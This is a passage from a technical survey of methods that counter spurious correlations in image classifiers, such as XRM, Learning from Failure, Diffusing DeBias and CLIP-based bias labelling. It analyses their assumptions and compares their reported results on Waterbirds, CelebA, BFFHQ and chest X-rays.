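All these methods treat the feature that a classifier learns most readily as the bias. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that the training data cannot justify this choice. Their example has a label with two values and two features, which could be the shape and the colour of a digit. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of the examples and colour for 85%. In one world, shape determines the label with some noise, and colour merely tends to accompany it. In the other, colour determines the label and shape is the accompaniment. Both worlds can produce exactly the same training set:

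| Which features agree with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

No algorithm that sees only these examples can tell which world they came from, so any choice between the features is wrong in one of those worlds. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that, for any such dataset, a different process, with different reliable features, could have generated the same data.

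Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four datasets of this kind. In each one, the misleading feature agrees with the label for only 10% of the test images. The last column is the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier that uses only the reliable feature.

| Reliable feature | Shape agrees in training | Colour agrees in training | Ordinary training | XRM with Group DRO | Reliable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
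| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

The first and last rows have indistinguishable training data, as do the two middle rows. XRM comes close to the best possible score when shape is the reliable feature, but it hurts performance badly when colour is. In the third row, it does worse than random guessing. The twins learn colour first in every case, so XRM marks the images whose colour disagrees with the label, and Group DRO pushes the final classifier towards shape.

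Other methods fail in the same way. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which also infers groups from a biased classifier, scored 67.2% when shape was reliable and 17.8% when colour was. Learning from Failure scored 21.2% when shape was reliable and 74.2% when colour was. A method given labels for which of the two batches each image came from scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

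### The assumption that the bias comes first

The methods therefore need the bias to be easier to learn than the intended feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a formal condition for this in a simplified model of network training. The bias dominates early training if

$$\beta^{s}\,(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the bias and the intended feature as signals, and $\alpha$ is the share of bias-aligned examples. When 95% of the examples are bias-aligned, the bias needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature. At 60% it must be five times as strong. This agrees with the earlier finding on Biased-MNIST that a biased model makes a poor predictor when colour and digit have only a weak link.

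If the condition holds, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on bias-aligned examples and above $\log 2$ on bias-conflicting ones, where $\log 2$ is the loss of a random guess between two classes. JTT exploits this period, but the theorem does not give its length, so JTT has to tune its stopping epoch.

Waterbirds and CelebA meet the assumption, since ordinary training on them fails on exactly the groups that break the correlation, but strong results on these benchmarks cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Suppose the task is to tell ripe bananas from unripe ones, and most of the ripe ones happen to be in bowls. Colour is the right cue and probably the easier one to learn, so XRM would mark oddly coloured bananas as the exceptions and push the classifier to rely on the bowls. Its model selection would not catch the error, because the validation bias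 labels come from the same twin networks.

A small amount of outside information can settle the question. JTT, for example, is tuned using true bias labels on the validation set. If its second stage lowered accuracy on the worst group, the tuning could set the number of repeats to one, which turns JTT back into ordinary training. ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, uses information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of each photograph. It searches for a way to split the data by time or place so that the relation between the misleading feature and the label differs as much as possible between the parts. It then trains the classifier to rely on features whose relation to the label stays the same. This works only if time or place is related to how the bias varies.

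Even when a network learns the bias first, a held-out mistake can come from a wrong target label instead. CrossSplit, a 2023 method for training with wrong labels, also trains two networks on separate halves of the data, and it treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign that the image's label is wrong. XRM treats the same mistake as evidence that the image conflicts with the bias. It would probably put a landbird mislabeled "waterbird" among the bias-conflicting waterbirds, and Group DRO would then give that image more weight.

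Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, make the related complaint that labels inferred from a model's behaviour do not show whether the supposed bias is gender, colour or something else. They use an image-generating model to break each picture into separate visual concepts, train a simple classifier on those concepts, and treat the ones that drive its confident predictions as the bias. The method still assumes that the classifier relies on the bias, so it would choose colour for the bananas too, but a person who could see that choice would know to reject it.

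## Making the predictor more biased on purpose: Diffusing DeBias

Once a classifier has memorised the bias-conflicting images, it stops misclassifying them, so its mistakes no longer indicate the bias. Just Train Twice avoids this by stopping training early, and XRM avoids it by classifying each image with a network that did not train on it.

Another approach is to make the auxiliary model depend so heavily on the bias that the exceptions barely influence it. To do this, researchers have changed its loss function, removed exceptions from its training set and, in Diffusing DeBias, replaced the training set with generated images.

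### Learning from Failure and its loss function

Learning from Failure, the 2020 method by Nam and colleagues, is the origin of this approach. It trains two networks side by side. One is meant to rely on the bias, and the other becomes the final classifier. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy (GCE) loss,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p,y)=\frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. At $q=1$ it is simply $1-p_y$. The loss was originally a remedy for wrong labels, because it lets a network neglect images that it finds hard to fit. Its gradient shows why:

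$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p_y^{\,q}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

Each image's gradient with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$ has the same direction as under cross-entropy (CE), but $p_y^{\,q}$ scales its size. Suppose that early in training the network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on a bias-aligned image and 1% on a bias-conflicting one. Under CE, the gradient on the correct class's score has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.10 for the aligned image and 0.99 for the conflicting one, so the conflicting image counts about ten times as much. With $q=0.7$, the scaling factors are 0.93 and 0.04, and the gradients shrink to 0.093 and 0.039. The aligned image now counts more than twice as much as the conflicting one, so training does little to correct a network that has begun to rely on colour.

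The final classifier trains on the same images with ordinary cross-entropy, weighting each image by

$$W(x)=\frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\mathrm{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the final classifier. An aligned image with a loss of 0.05 in the biased network and 0.5 in the other has a weight of 0.09. A bias-conflicting image with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 has a weight of 0.75. If the biased network memorises that second image and its loss drops to 0.05, the weight drops to 0.05 as well, and the final classifier all but ignores the kind of image it most needs.

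Nam and colleagues tested how much the special loss matters by replacing it with ordinary cross-entropy in the biased network. On coloured digits with 99% bias-aligned images, the full method scored 74.0% on unbiased test data and ordinary training scored 50.3%. With the loss replaced, the method scored 49.9%, so the gain disappeared. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the full method scored 41.4%, ordinary training 22.7%, and the method with the replaced loss 25.2%.

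### Removing the exceptions first: BiasEnsemble

The GCE loss reduces the influence of the exceptions but does not eliminate it. In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues compared a biased network trained with this loss to one trained with true bias labels. Although only 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting, the GCE network did better on unbiased test images, so it had learned part of the real task. Its weights also separated bias-conflicting images from the rest less clearly.

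They then varied the biased network's training set directly, using ordinary cross-entropy and leaving the final classifier's training set unchanged. On coloured digits, the final classifier scored 58.5% when the biased network trained on everything and 81.6% when it trained without 80% of the bias-conflicting images. Removing 80% of the aligned images as well lowered the score to 63.2%. The biased network therefore needs to train on few bias-conflicting images and many aligned ones.

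Their method, BiasEnsemble, approximates this filter without bias labels. It trains five networks with the GCE loss for 500 steps each, a hundredth as long as the main training run. A network flags an image if it gives the correct class a probability below 99%, and BiasEnsemble drops the images that at least three networks flag. Five networks work better than one because a bias such as gender consists of several visible features, and networks with different random starting points learn different ones. One might rely mainly on the lips and another on the hair.

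BFFHQ is a set of face photographs in which the target label is "young" or "old" and the bias attribute is gender, with most young faces female and most old faces male. With 1% bias-conflicting images, Learning from Failure scored 69.2% on unbiased test images, and adding BiasEnsemble raised the score to 75.1%.

On BFFHQ, the filter kept 92% of the aligned images and 24% of the conflicting ones. Out of 10,000 training images, it would discard about 76 of the 100 conflicting images and about 770 aligned ones, so only 9% of the discarded images would be conflicting. They would make a very impure predicted group for Group DRO. The impurity does little harm here because the discarded images are left out of only the biased network's training set, which can spare a few hundred aligned images.

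### Voting by a committee: LWBC

Kim, Hwang and colleagues found in *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* that a single biased classifier is an unreliable detector. On CelebA, the share of blond men among its mistakes varied by up to four percentage points when only the random starting values changed, and by much more when the learning rate changed.

Their method, learning with biased committee (LWBC), uses 40 small classifiers on CelebA, all built on one frozen network that learned its features without labels. Each classifier trains on its own random sample of 300 images. Such a sample contains two or three blond men on average, too few to teach the classifier much about them. An image that $c$ of the $m$ classifiers get right receives the weight

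$$w=\frac{1}{c/m+0.02}$$

in the training of the main classifier. The weight is 50 if every classifier fails, 1.9 if half of them succeed, and about 1 if all do.

Replacing a single biased classifier with the committee raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 64.1% to 81.3%. Part of the gain may come from the graded weights, since the single-classifier version gave every misclassified image a weight of 50 and every other image a weight of 1. Kim and colleagues report that results on CelebA fluctuate noticeably from run to run because the samples are random.

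LWBC differs from BiasEnsemble in that each committee member also learns, during training, to imitate the main classifier on images outside its own sample. The committee gradually becomes less biased and gives more weight to the images that the main classifier still gets wrong. This step added another 4.2 points, which suggests that the most biased auxiliary model is not always the most useful.

Other repairs combine these ideas. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) trains an ensemble of classifiers with the GCE loss. In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) train two biased networks. The method trains on images that both networks are confident about and leaves out images that neither is confident about. If only one network is confident, the method assumes that this network has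 memorised the image and reverses the training step to make it forget. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses simple early stopping, taking its CelebA pseudo-labels from a network trained for a single epoch.

### A medical case: chest X-rays

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, tested a biased predictor on medical images. The first task was to recognise pneumonia, and the bias attribute was the collection that an X-ray came from. They took 5,000 pneumonia cases from one collection, MIMIC-CXR, and 5,000 healthy cases from another, NIH. They added 50, 250 or 500 pneumonia cases from NIH and the same number of healthy cases from MIMIC-CXR, so that the collection agreed with the diagnosis for about 99%, 95% or 90% of the images. The second task was to recognise a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the bias attribute was gender.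 One training set had 800 men and 100 women with the condition, and 100 healthy men and 800 healthy women. Another swapped the genders.

The bias predictor is a network trained with the GCE loss to predict the diagnosis. Luo and colleagues choose the output cut-off that maximises the sum of its accuracies on ill and healthy training images. Images above the cut-off get one pseudo-label and the rest get the other. If the network has learned to recognise the collection instead of the disease, these pseudo-labels indicate the collection. For the gender task, Luo and colleagues also train a second network to predict the first one's pseudo-labels, which strengthens the bias further.

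The final classifier's loss uses the pseudo-labels in the same correction as uLA, with its strength $\eta$ set to 1. During training, the loss takes each diagnosis's share among images with the same pseudo-label and adds the logarithm of that share to the classifier's score for that diagnosis.

Luo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. The table shows the average of two AUCs, one on bias-aligned and one on bias-conflicting test images.

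| Training set | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Luo and colleagues | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 90% aligned | 63.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| Pneumonia, 95% aligned | 59.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| Pneumonia, 99% aligned | 52.0 | 70.9 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Pneumothorax, mostly men | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Pneumothorax, mostly women | 82.8 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

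At the 99% setting, the ordinary classifier had an AUC of 4.9 on the bias-conflicting images. About 95% of the time, it gave a healthy patient from MIMIC-CXR a higher pneumonia score than a pneumonia patient from NIH.

Pseudo-labels did as well as true labels when 10% of the images broke the pattern, but 4.7 points worse when only 1% did. The gap was wider on PadChest, a separate dataset not used in training. At 1%, the AUC there was 78.9 with pseudo-labels and 89.9 with true ones. At 5%, Learning from Failure did better on PadChest than the pseudo-label method, 88.6 to 82.7.

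The gender results are much weaker. On the training set where most of the ill patients were men, the method left the AUC at 90.2 on aligned images and 77.1 on conflicting ones, about as far apart as with ordinary training. Group DRO with true labels reached 85.8 and 84.0. The method probably did worse here because gender is a harder shortcut to learn than the collection, so the biased network captures it less cleanly. The method also relied on some bias information, because Luo and colleagues chose each model on a validation set with equal numbers from every group.

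### Diffusing DeBias: a training set of generated images

In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier repairs are incomplete as long as the auxiliary model trains on real images, because some exceptions always remain among those images. They train it on synthetic images instead.

The images come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. Ciranni and colleagues train one from scratch on the biased dataset, giving it each image's target label. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, the model should mostly draw waterbirds on water. The technique of classifier-free guidance can exaggerate this. During training, the model works without the label some of the time, so it learns to predict the noise in a picture both with and without knowing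 the class. During generation, it combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t,t,y)-w\,\epsilon(x_t,t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon(x_t,t,y)$ is the noise predicted for class $y$, and $\epsilon(x_t,t)$ is the noise predicted without a class. The guidance strength $w$ sets how strongly the picture is pushed towards whatever distinguishes the class. At $w=0$ there is no push, and higher values give more typical, less varied pictures.

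Ciranni and colleagues generate 1,000 images per class and train the auxiliary model, which they call the bias amplifier, only on these images with ordinary cross-entropy. The model doesn't need early stopping because it never trains on real exceptions and so cannot memorise them.

Two people checked the generated images for the bias, and an image-captioning model described them. For Waterbirds, the most frequent words in the captions included the background as well as the bird. These checks confirm that the bias is present, but not that it is stronger than in the real data. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva et al., 2025), which shares two authors with Diffusing DeBias, shows that the same trained diffusion model can either amplify or reduce a bias, depending on how it generates images. Stronger guidance and more generation steps raised the share of bias-aligned images, while low values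 of both could push it below the share in the training set. Even without amplification, the bias amplifier would still have the advantage, shared with XRM's twins, of not training on the images it has to judge.

### Two recipes for using the mistakes

Recipe I turns the amplifier's mistakes into pseudo-labels for Group DRO. It runs the amplifier on every real training image and marks an image as bias-conflicting if

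$$\hat y\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal L>\mu+\gamma\sigma$$

where $\hat y$ is the amplifier's answer, $\mathcal L$ its loss on that image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the loss over the training set. With $\gamma=3$, only mistakes with an exceptionally high loss count. All other images count as bias-aligned, which gives two groups per class.

Recipe II keeps the structure of Learning from Failure but replaces its biased network with the frozen amplifier. Each image's weight is the amplifier's loss divided by the sum of the amplifier's and the final classifier's losses.

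Ciranni and colleagues report that the amplifier's mistakes alone, without the loss filter, identify aligned and conflicting images with an accuracy of 89% on Waterbirds and 96% on BFFHQ. They describe this as very high, but if it is the share of all training images labelled correctly, it is not very informative. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images are bias-conflicting, so labelling every image aligned would be 95% accurate. Their version of BFFHQ has 19,200 images, of which 96 are bias-conflicting. An accuracy of 96% means 768 wrong labels, so even if the amplifier found all 96 bias-conflicting images, they would make up at most 11% of the images it labelled as conflicting. The same limit on Waterbirds is 31%.

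The filter helps most where the exceptions are rarest. On BFFHQ, accuracy on bias-conflicting test images was 74.7% with the filter and 71.4% when all the mistakes were used. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.8% with the filter and 90.3% without it, so Group DRO again worked almost as well with an impure group.

### Results

The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, accuracy on bias-conflicting images for BFFHQ, and average accuracy on the other two datasets. BAR (Biased Action Recognition) contains photographs of six actions, such as climbing and diving. The training images show each action in its typical setting, and the test images show the actions in other settings.

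| Method | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BAR | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 60.1% | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% | – |
| Diffusing DeBias, Recipe I | 90.8 ± 0.7% | 74.7 ± 2.4% | 70.4 ± 1.4% | 39.8 ± 0.5% |
| Diffusing DeBias, Recipe II | 91.6 ± 0.2% | 70.9 ± 0.1% | 72.8 ± 1.0% | 37.5 ± 0.8% |
| Group DRO, true labels | 91.4 ± 1.1% | – | – | – |

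Both recipes match Group DRO with true labels on Waterbirds, and neither is consistently better than the other. Their lead over the best earlier methods is sometimes small. On BFFHQ, for example, the 2024 method ETF-Debias had reached 73.6%, which is within the run-to-run variation of Recipe I's result.

Recipe II and Learning from Failure differ mainly in the biased network, so comparing them should isolate the effect of the synthetic images. The comparison suggests gains of 8 to 14 points. But Ciranni and colleagues took the baseline scores from earlier papers, and such scores depend heavily on the training set-up. The VB-Mitigator benchmark measured 94.4% for Learning from Failure on Waterbirds, more than either recipe reached. The gains on BFFHQ and BAR are probably better evidence, though their baselines also come from earlier papers.

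The gains on BAR are surprising because its training set was built from typical pairs of action and place, so it should contain almost no clear exceptions. Kim and colleagues' committee gave low weights to images of scuba divers surrounded by blue water and higher weights to images of people diving from a platform, so the useful images may be those in which the typical background takes up less of the picture.

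### How many images, and how much guidance

Ciranni and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds experiment with fewer synthetic images. The main text describes the counts as images per class, but the appendix and the headline scores show that they are totals over both classes.

| Synthetic images in total | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe I | 86.3% | 87.1% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
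| Recipe II | 84.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.8% | 91.6% |

A hundred generated images are enough to raise worst-group accuracy more than 20 points above ordinary training. This fits the idea that a bias is easy to learn, since a model needs few examples to tell water from forest.

The effect of guidance is less regular. With Recipe II, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% without guidance, 91.6% at a strength of 1, and between 88.0% and 89.9% at strengths of 2, 3 and 5. Very strong guidance makes the images less varied, which may offset the benefit of making them more biased, though some of the differences are probably noise. The main Waterbirds scores are the highest in both ablations, so they may be slightly optimistic.

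### Cost, unbiased data and missing exceptions

The diffusion model takes more compute than any other part of the method. Training it on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on one graphics card, even with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. By comparison, XRM's twins take about as much compute as one ordinary training run, and BiasEnsemble's five extra networks take 5% of the main run's steps. Ciranni and colleagues add that the quality of the generated images may fall when the training set is very small.

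In exchange, the method needs no validation set with bias labels to decide when to stop training the auxiliary model. Users still have to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and the penalty on large parameters, which differ between datasets, and an incorrect choice could be hard to notice without bias labels.

The method should also do no harm on unbiased data, since users may not know whether their dataset is biased. On CIFAR-10, which has no deliberate bias, Recipe I scored 84.2% and Recipe II 83.9%, against 83.3% for ordinary training. The amplifier's mistakes there are presumably just difficult images, and giving them extra weight did not hurt accuracy. But CIFAR-10 has balanced classes and few wrong labels. The test does not cover a dataset where the easiest feature is the right one, as with colour and ripe bananas, or one where many of the high-loss images are mislabelled.

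Every method in this section also needs some exceptions to the bias in the training set, because otherwise the detector has nothing to find. *BiasEdit* (2026) tests training sets in which every image follows the bias. After training on such sets, existing debiasing methods often scored below random guessing on bias-conflicting test images. BiasEdit uses image generation for the opposite purpose to Diffusing DeBias. It detects the bias attribute and edits it in existing images to create the missing exceptions and a less biased validation set for choosing the model.

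## Labelling the bias attribute with vision-language models

A predictor that learns from a biased classifier detects whichever feature the classifier learned first, which may not be the bias. If someone can name the bias, a vision-language model can label it directly. Such a model has learned from images and their captions, so it can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting new images by a text description without any labelled examples of the task.

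### One picture, two descriptions

CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, uses an image encoder and a text encoder to turn pictures and sentences into vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million image-text pairs brings each picture's vector close to that of its own caption and moves it away from those of other captions. To label a bias attribute, a user writes one sentence, or prompt, for each value. For the backgrounds in Waterbirds, these could be "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water". Each picture gets the value whose prompt has the higher cosine similarity to it.

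Suppose a picture of a duck among trees has a similarity of 0.27 with the forest prompt and 0.22 with the water prompt. Its label is then "forest". A formula turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(a\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(v,w_a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(s\cos(v,w_{a'})\big)}$$

Here $v$ is the picture's vector, $w_a$ is the vector of the prompt for value $a$, and $s$ is a scale that sets how sharply the probabilities separate. The duck has an 82% chance of being in a forest with $s=30$ and a 99% chance with $s=100$. The label is "forest" in both cases, but PG-DRO, which splits each image between groups, would put 18% of the duck's weight in the water group with $s=30$ and 1% with $s=100$.

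In 2023, Ghosal and Li tested a version of PG-DRO that used no labelled images, only the names of the backgrounds or genders, and found it comparable to Group DRO with true labels.

### Debiased Prompt Tuning

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, measured how accurate such labels are and compared CLIP with two other ways of estimating the bias attribute. One clusters the image features with k-means, using as many clusters as the attribute has values. The other treats the images that an ordinarily trained classifier gets wrong as bias-conflicting. A third dataset, MetaShift, contains cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. The table shows the accuracy of the bias labels in the group where they are least accurate, first with a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) and then with a smaller one (ResNet-50).

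| Source of bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clusters | 17.9 / 57.1% | 62.4 / 95.5% | 13.3 / 16.8% |
| Classifier's mistakes | 16.1 / 5.4% | 16.5 / 12.9% | 40.3 / 37.2% |
| CLIP prompts | 72.0 / 68.1% | 97.1 / 95.8% | 85.3 / 84.9% |

The CelebA result is strong for a method that uses no gender labels. If at least 97.1% of every group is labelled correctly, the group predicted to be blond men includes at least 1,347 of the 1,387 actual blond men and at most about 660 women, a precision of 67% or more. SSA's predictor, which Nam and colleagues trained on a small labelled subset, found at most 84% of the blond men.

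The Waterbirds result is much weaker than it looks from the 72% score. All four scores for the other two methods match a whole number of images out of 56, the number of waterbirds on land in the training set. CLIP's 72.0% and 68.1% match no whole number out of 56, or out of 184, the number of landbirds on water, so its least accurate group must be one of the two large ones. If that group is waterbirds on water, the larger CLIP model labels about 296 of them as waterbirds on land, a group with only 56 real members. If it is landbirds on land, the model labels about 980 of them as landbirds on water, a group with only 184. Either way, at most 16% of the images in one predicted rare group belong there.

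Jiang and colleagues use these labels to adapt CLIP to the target task. Both encoders stay frozen, and training changes only a few vectors that take the place of the words "a photo of a" before the class name, a technique called prompt tuning. Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT) gives each image in group $g$ the weight

$$\hat w_g\propto\frac{1}{N_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big]$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the predicted group, $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class in that group, and $\eta$ sets how much extra weight a difficult group gets. At $\eta=0$, all groups in a class have equal total weight. At $\eta=5$, a group with an average of 0.5 has 7.4 times the total weight of one with an average of 0.9. DPT then rescales the weights so that every class counts equally, and it updates them with each batch.

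The next table gives the final worst-group accuracy with the larger CLIP. DPS+RNS retrains the last attention layer of the image encoder.

| Method | True bias labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without training | None | 43.2% | 82.9% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary prompt tuning | None | 58.4% | 23.9% | 90.8% |
| DPT | None | 86.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DPS+RNS | Validation set | 88.2% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
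| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 87.4% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

Ordinary prompt tuning on CelebA raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.4% but lowered worst-group accuracy by 59 points, so a few trainable vectors are enough to learn the shortcut. DPT is within a point of Group DRO on all three datasets, but with the smaller CLIP it is 2.5 points behind on Waterbirds and 1.5 points ahead on CelebA.

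A separate experiment isolates the effect of the labels by keeping the same reweighting and settings and replacing only the bias labels for training and validation:

| Source of bias labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clusters | 47.8% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| Classifier's mistakes | 63.2% | 55.6% | 91.6% |
| CLIP prompts | 86.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| True labels | 87.1% | 88.3% | 92.3% |

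MetaShift is a weak test of the labels, since k-means clusters that were right on 13% of their worst group did as well as the true labels. Waterbirds is more informative. The result with CLIP's labels was only 0.6 points lower than with the true labels, although CLIP mislabelled more than a quarter of a large group. One likely reason is that the labeller and the final classifier use the same frozen image vectors. If CLIP mistakes a lake for a forest, the classifier probably does too, so it treats the picture as a waterbird on land, just as the label does. A separate network might not share these mistakes, and the wrong labels could then do more harm.

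Even with the true labels, DPT scored only 87.1% on Waterbirds, below the 91.4% of Group DRO on a fully trained network, so the frozen features probably limit DPT there more than the labels do. But training takes less than ten minutes on any of the three datasets once the image features are stored.

### What naming the attribute requires

This approach uses a sentence for each value of the attribute instead of a labelled subset, and it needs no bias labels for validation either. But somebody must know what the bias is. Jiang and colleagues consider the method most useful for known fairness problems, such as bias by age, gender or skin colour, and for cases where an expert can name the misleading cue. It cannot handle a cue that CLIP does not recognise or that words do not describe well.

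The wording of the prompts matters too. Three papers report different zero-shot worst-group accuracies for the larger CLIP on Waterbirds: 43.2% in Jiang and colleagues; 31.9% in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026); and 27.6% in *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Differences in the prompts probably account for most of the spread.

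Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested how the prompts that label the background affect their own method. Worst-group accuracy was 79.8% with the words "water" and "land", 67.4% with the broader "fluid" and "ground", and 80.1% with averages over five specific terms such as "lake water" and "grassland". Changing the sentence around the words changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Without bias labels, a user could not easily tell that "fluid" was a poor choice.

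### The same method with and without true labels

The method in that paper, density-aware translation (DAT), corrects CLIP's own predictions without training anything. It collects a small set of reference images for each group, 56 per group on Waterbirds. For a new picture, it first measures the similarity to a prompt for each group, such as "a photo of a waterbird in land". It then checks how unusual the picture looks beside that group's reference images, by comparing the distance to its nearest neighbours with the distances between those neighbours and theirs. The corrected score is

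$$\tilde s_{y,a}(x)=\frac{s_{y,a}(x)}{\big(D_{y,a}(x)+\varepsilon\big)^{\lambda}}$$

where $s_{y,a}$ is the similarity, $D_{y,a}$ measures how unusual the picture is, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a waterbird on land has a similarity of 0.26 with the prompt for landbirds on land and 0.25 with the correct one. If it is more unusual among the landbirds, with a $D$ of 1.10 against 1.02, then at $\lambda=1$ the scores become 0.236 and 0.245, and the correct group wins.

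DAT uses true bias labels to sort the reference images into groups, while its variant DAT\* uses prompts instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy. AltCLIP and BiomedCLIP are variants of CLIP, and BiomedCLIP was trained on biomedical images.

| Dataset | Model | CLIP alone | DAT, true labels | DAT\*, prompt labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
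| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 75.1% | 63.7% |
| Waterbirds | AltCLIP | 35.8% | 81.3% | 56.2% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 65.2% | 72.4% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 18.6% |

On CelebA, where CLIP recognises gender almost perfectly, using the prompt labels instead of the true ones lowered performance by at most 2.3 points. On Waterbirds the loss was between 3.5 and 25 points. Part of it may come from $\lambda$, which was 10 for DAT and 1 for DAT\* on this dataset. FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land use, and its bias attribute is the continent. A prompt such as "Over Europe" describes a picture of a single building poorly, and the prompt labels gained only half a point over CLIP alone, compared with almost ten for the true labels.

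In the X-ray row, where the attribute is the patient's gender, prompts seem to do better than true labels, but the smallest test groups probably have only about 23 or 29 patients, because the scores match fractions with those denominators. One patient would then move a score by three or four points.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also deliberately put up to 15% of the reference images into the wrong groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed within about three points of its original value for all three versions of CLIP. Using CLIP's own labels, however, lowered it by eleven points for two of those versions. The most likely explanations are that CLIP mislabels more than 15% of the images in some groups, and that its mistakes are concentrated in particular kinds of image.

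### Whether the labeller shares the bias

A vision-language model can learn the same correlation it is supposed to detect. Ye and colleagues describe how this happens in CLIP. A caption such as "a photo of a landbird" usually names only the main object, but most of the pictures with that caption also show land. Training pulls the caption's vector towards everything those pictures have in common, including the land. As a result, CLIP tends to match a waterbird in a forest with the word "landbird".

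When CLIP labels the background instead of the bird, the bird could influence the label, so that CLIP calls the forest behind a duck "water". Such errors would move images out of the rare groups, but Jiang and colleagues' figures show little sign of them. On Waterbirds, CLIP was least accurate on a group where bird and background agree. On CelebA, the larger model was at least 97.1% accurate on every group, including blond men.

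Labelling could be harder when a dataset has several misleading cues. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models on CelebA, which has one misleading cue, and on UrbanCars, which has two. They measured how well the models recognise the target label without training, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well the models would label the cues. But a model that identifies a country car by the cow next to it would probably also use the cow to identify a country background.

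The table shows Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property of the model | Overall accuracy on ImageNet | Worst group, CelebA | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models recognise more objects, but they are no better at ignoring two misleading cues at once, here the background and an object beside the car. When only the size of the image encoder changed, the larger version gained 2.6 points on ImageNet on average and lost 4.2 points on the worst group of UrbanCars. The larger version did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so size seems to make little difference, and the evidence that it does harm is weak. Across the 194 models, the correlation between size and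 accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both cues agree with the car, 0.49 where only the background conflicts, 0.25 where only the object beside the car conflicts, and 0.16 where both conflict.

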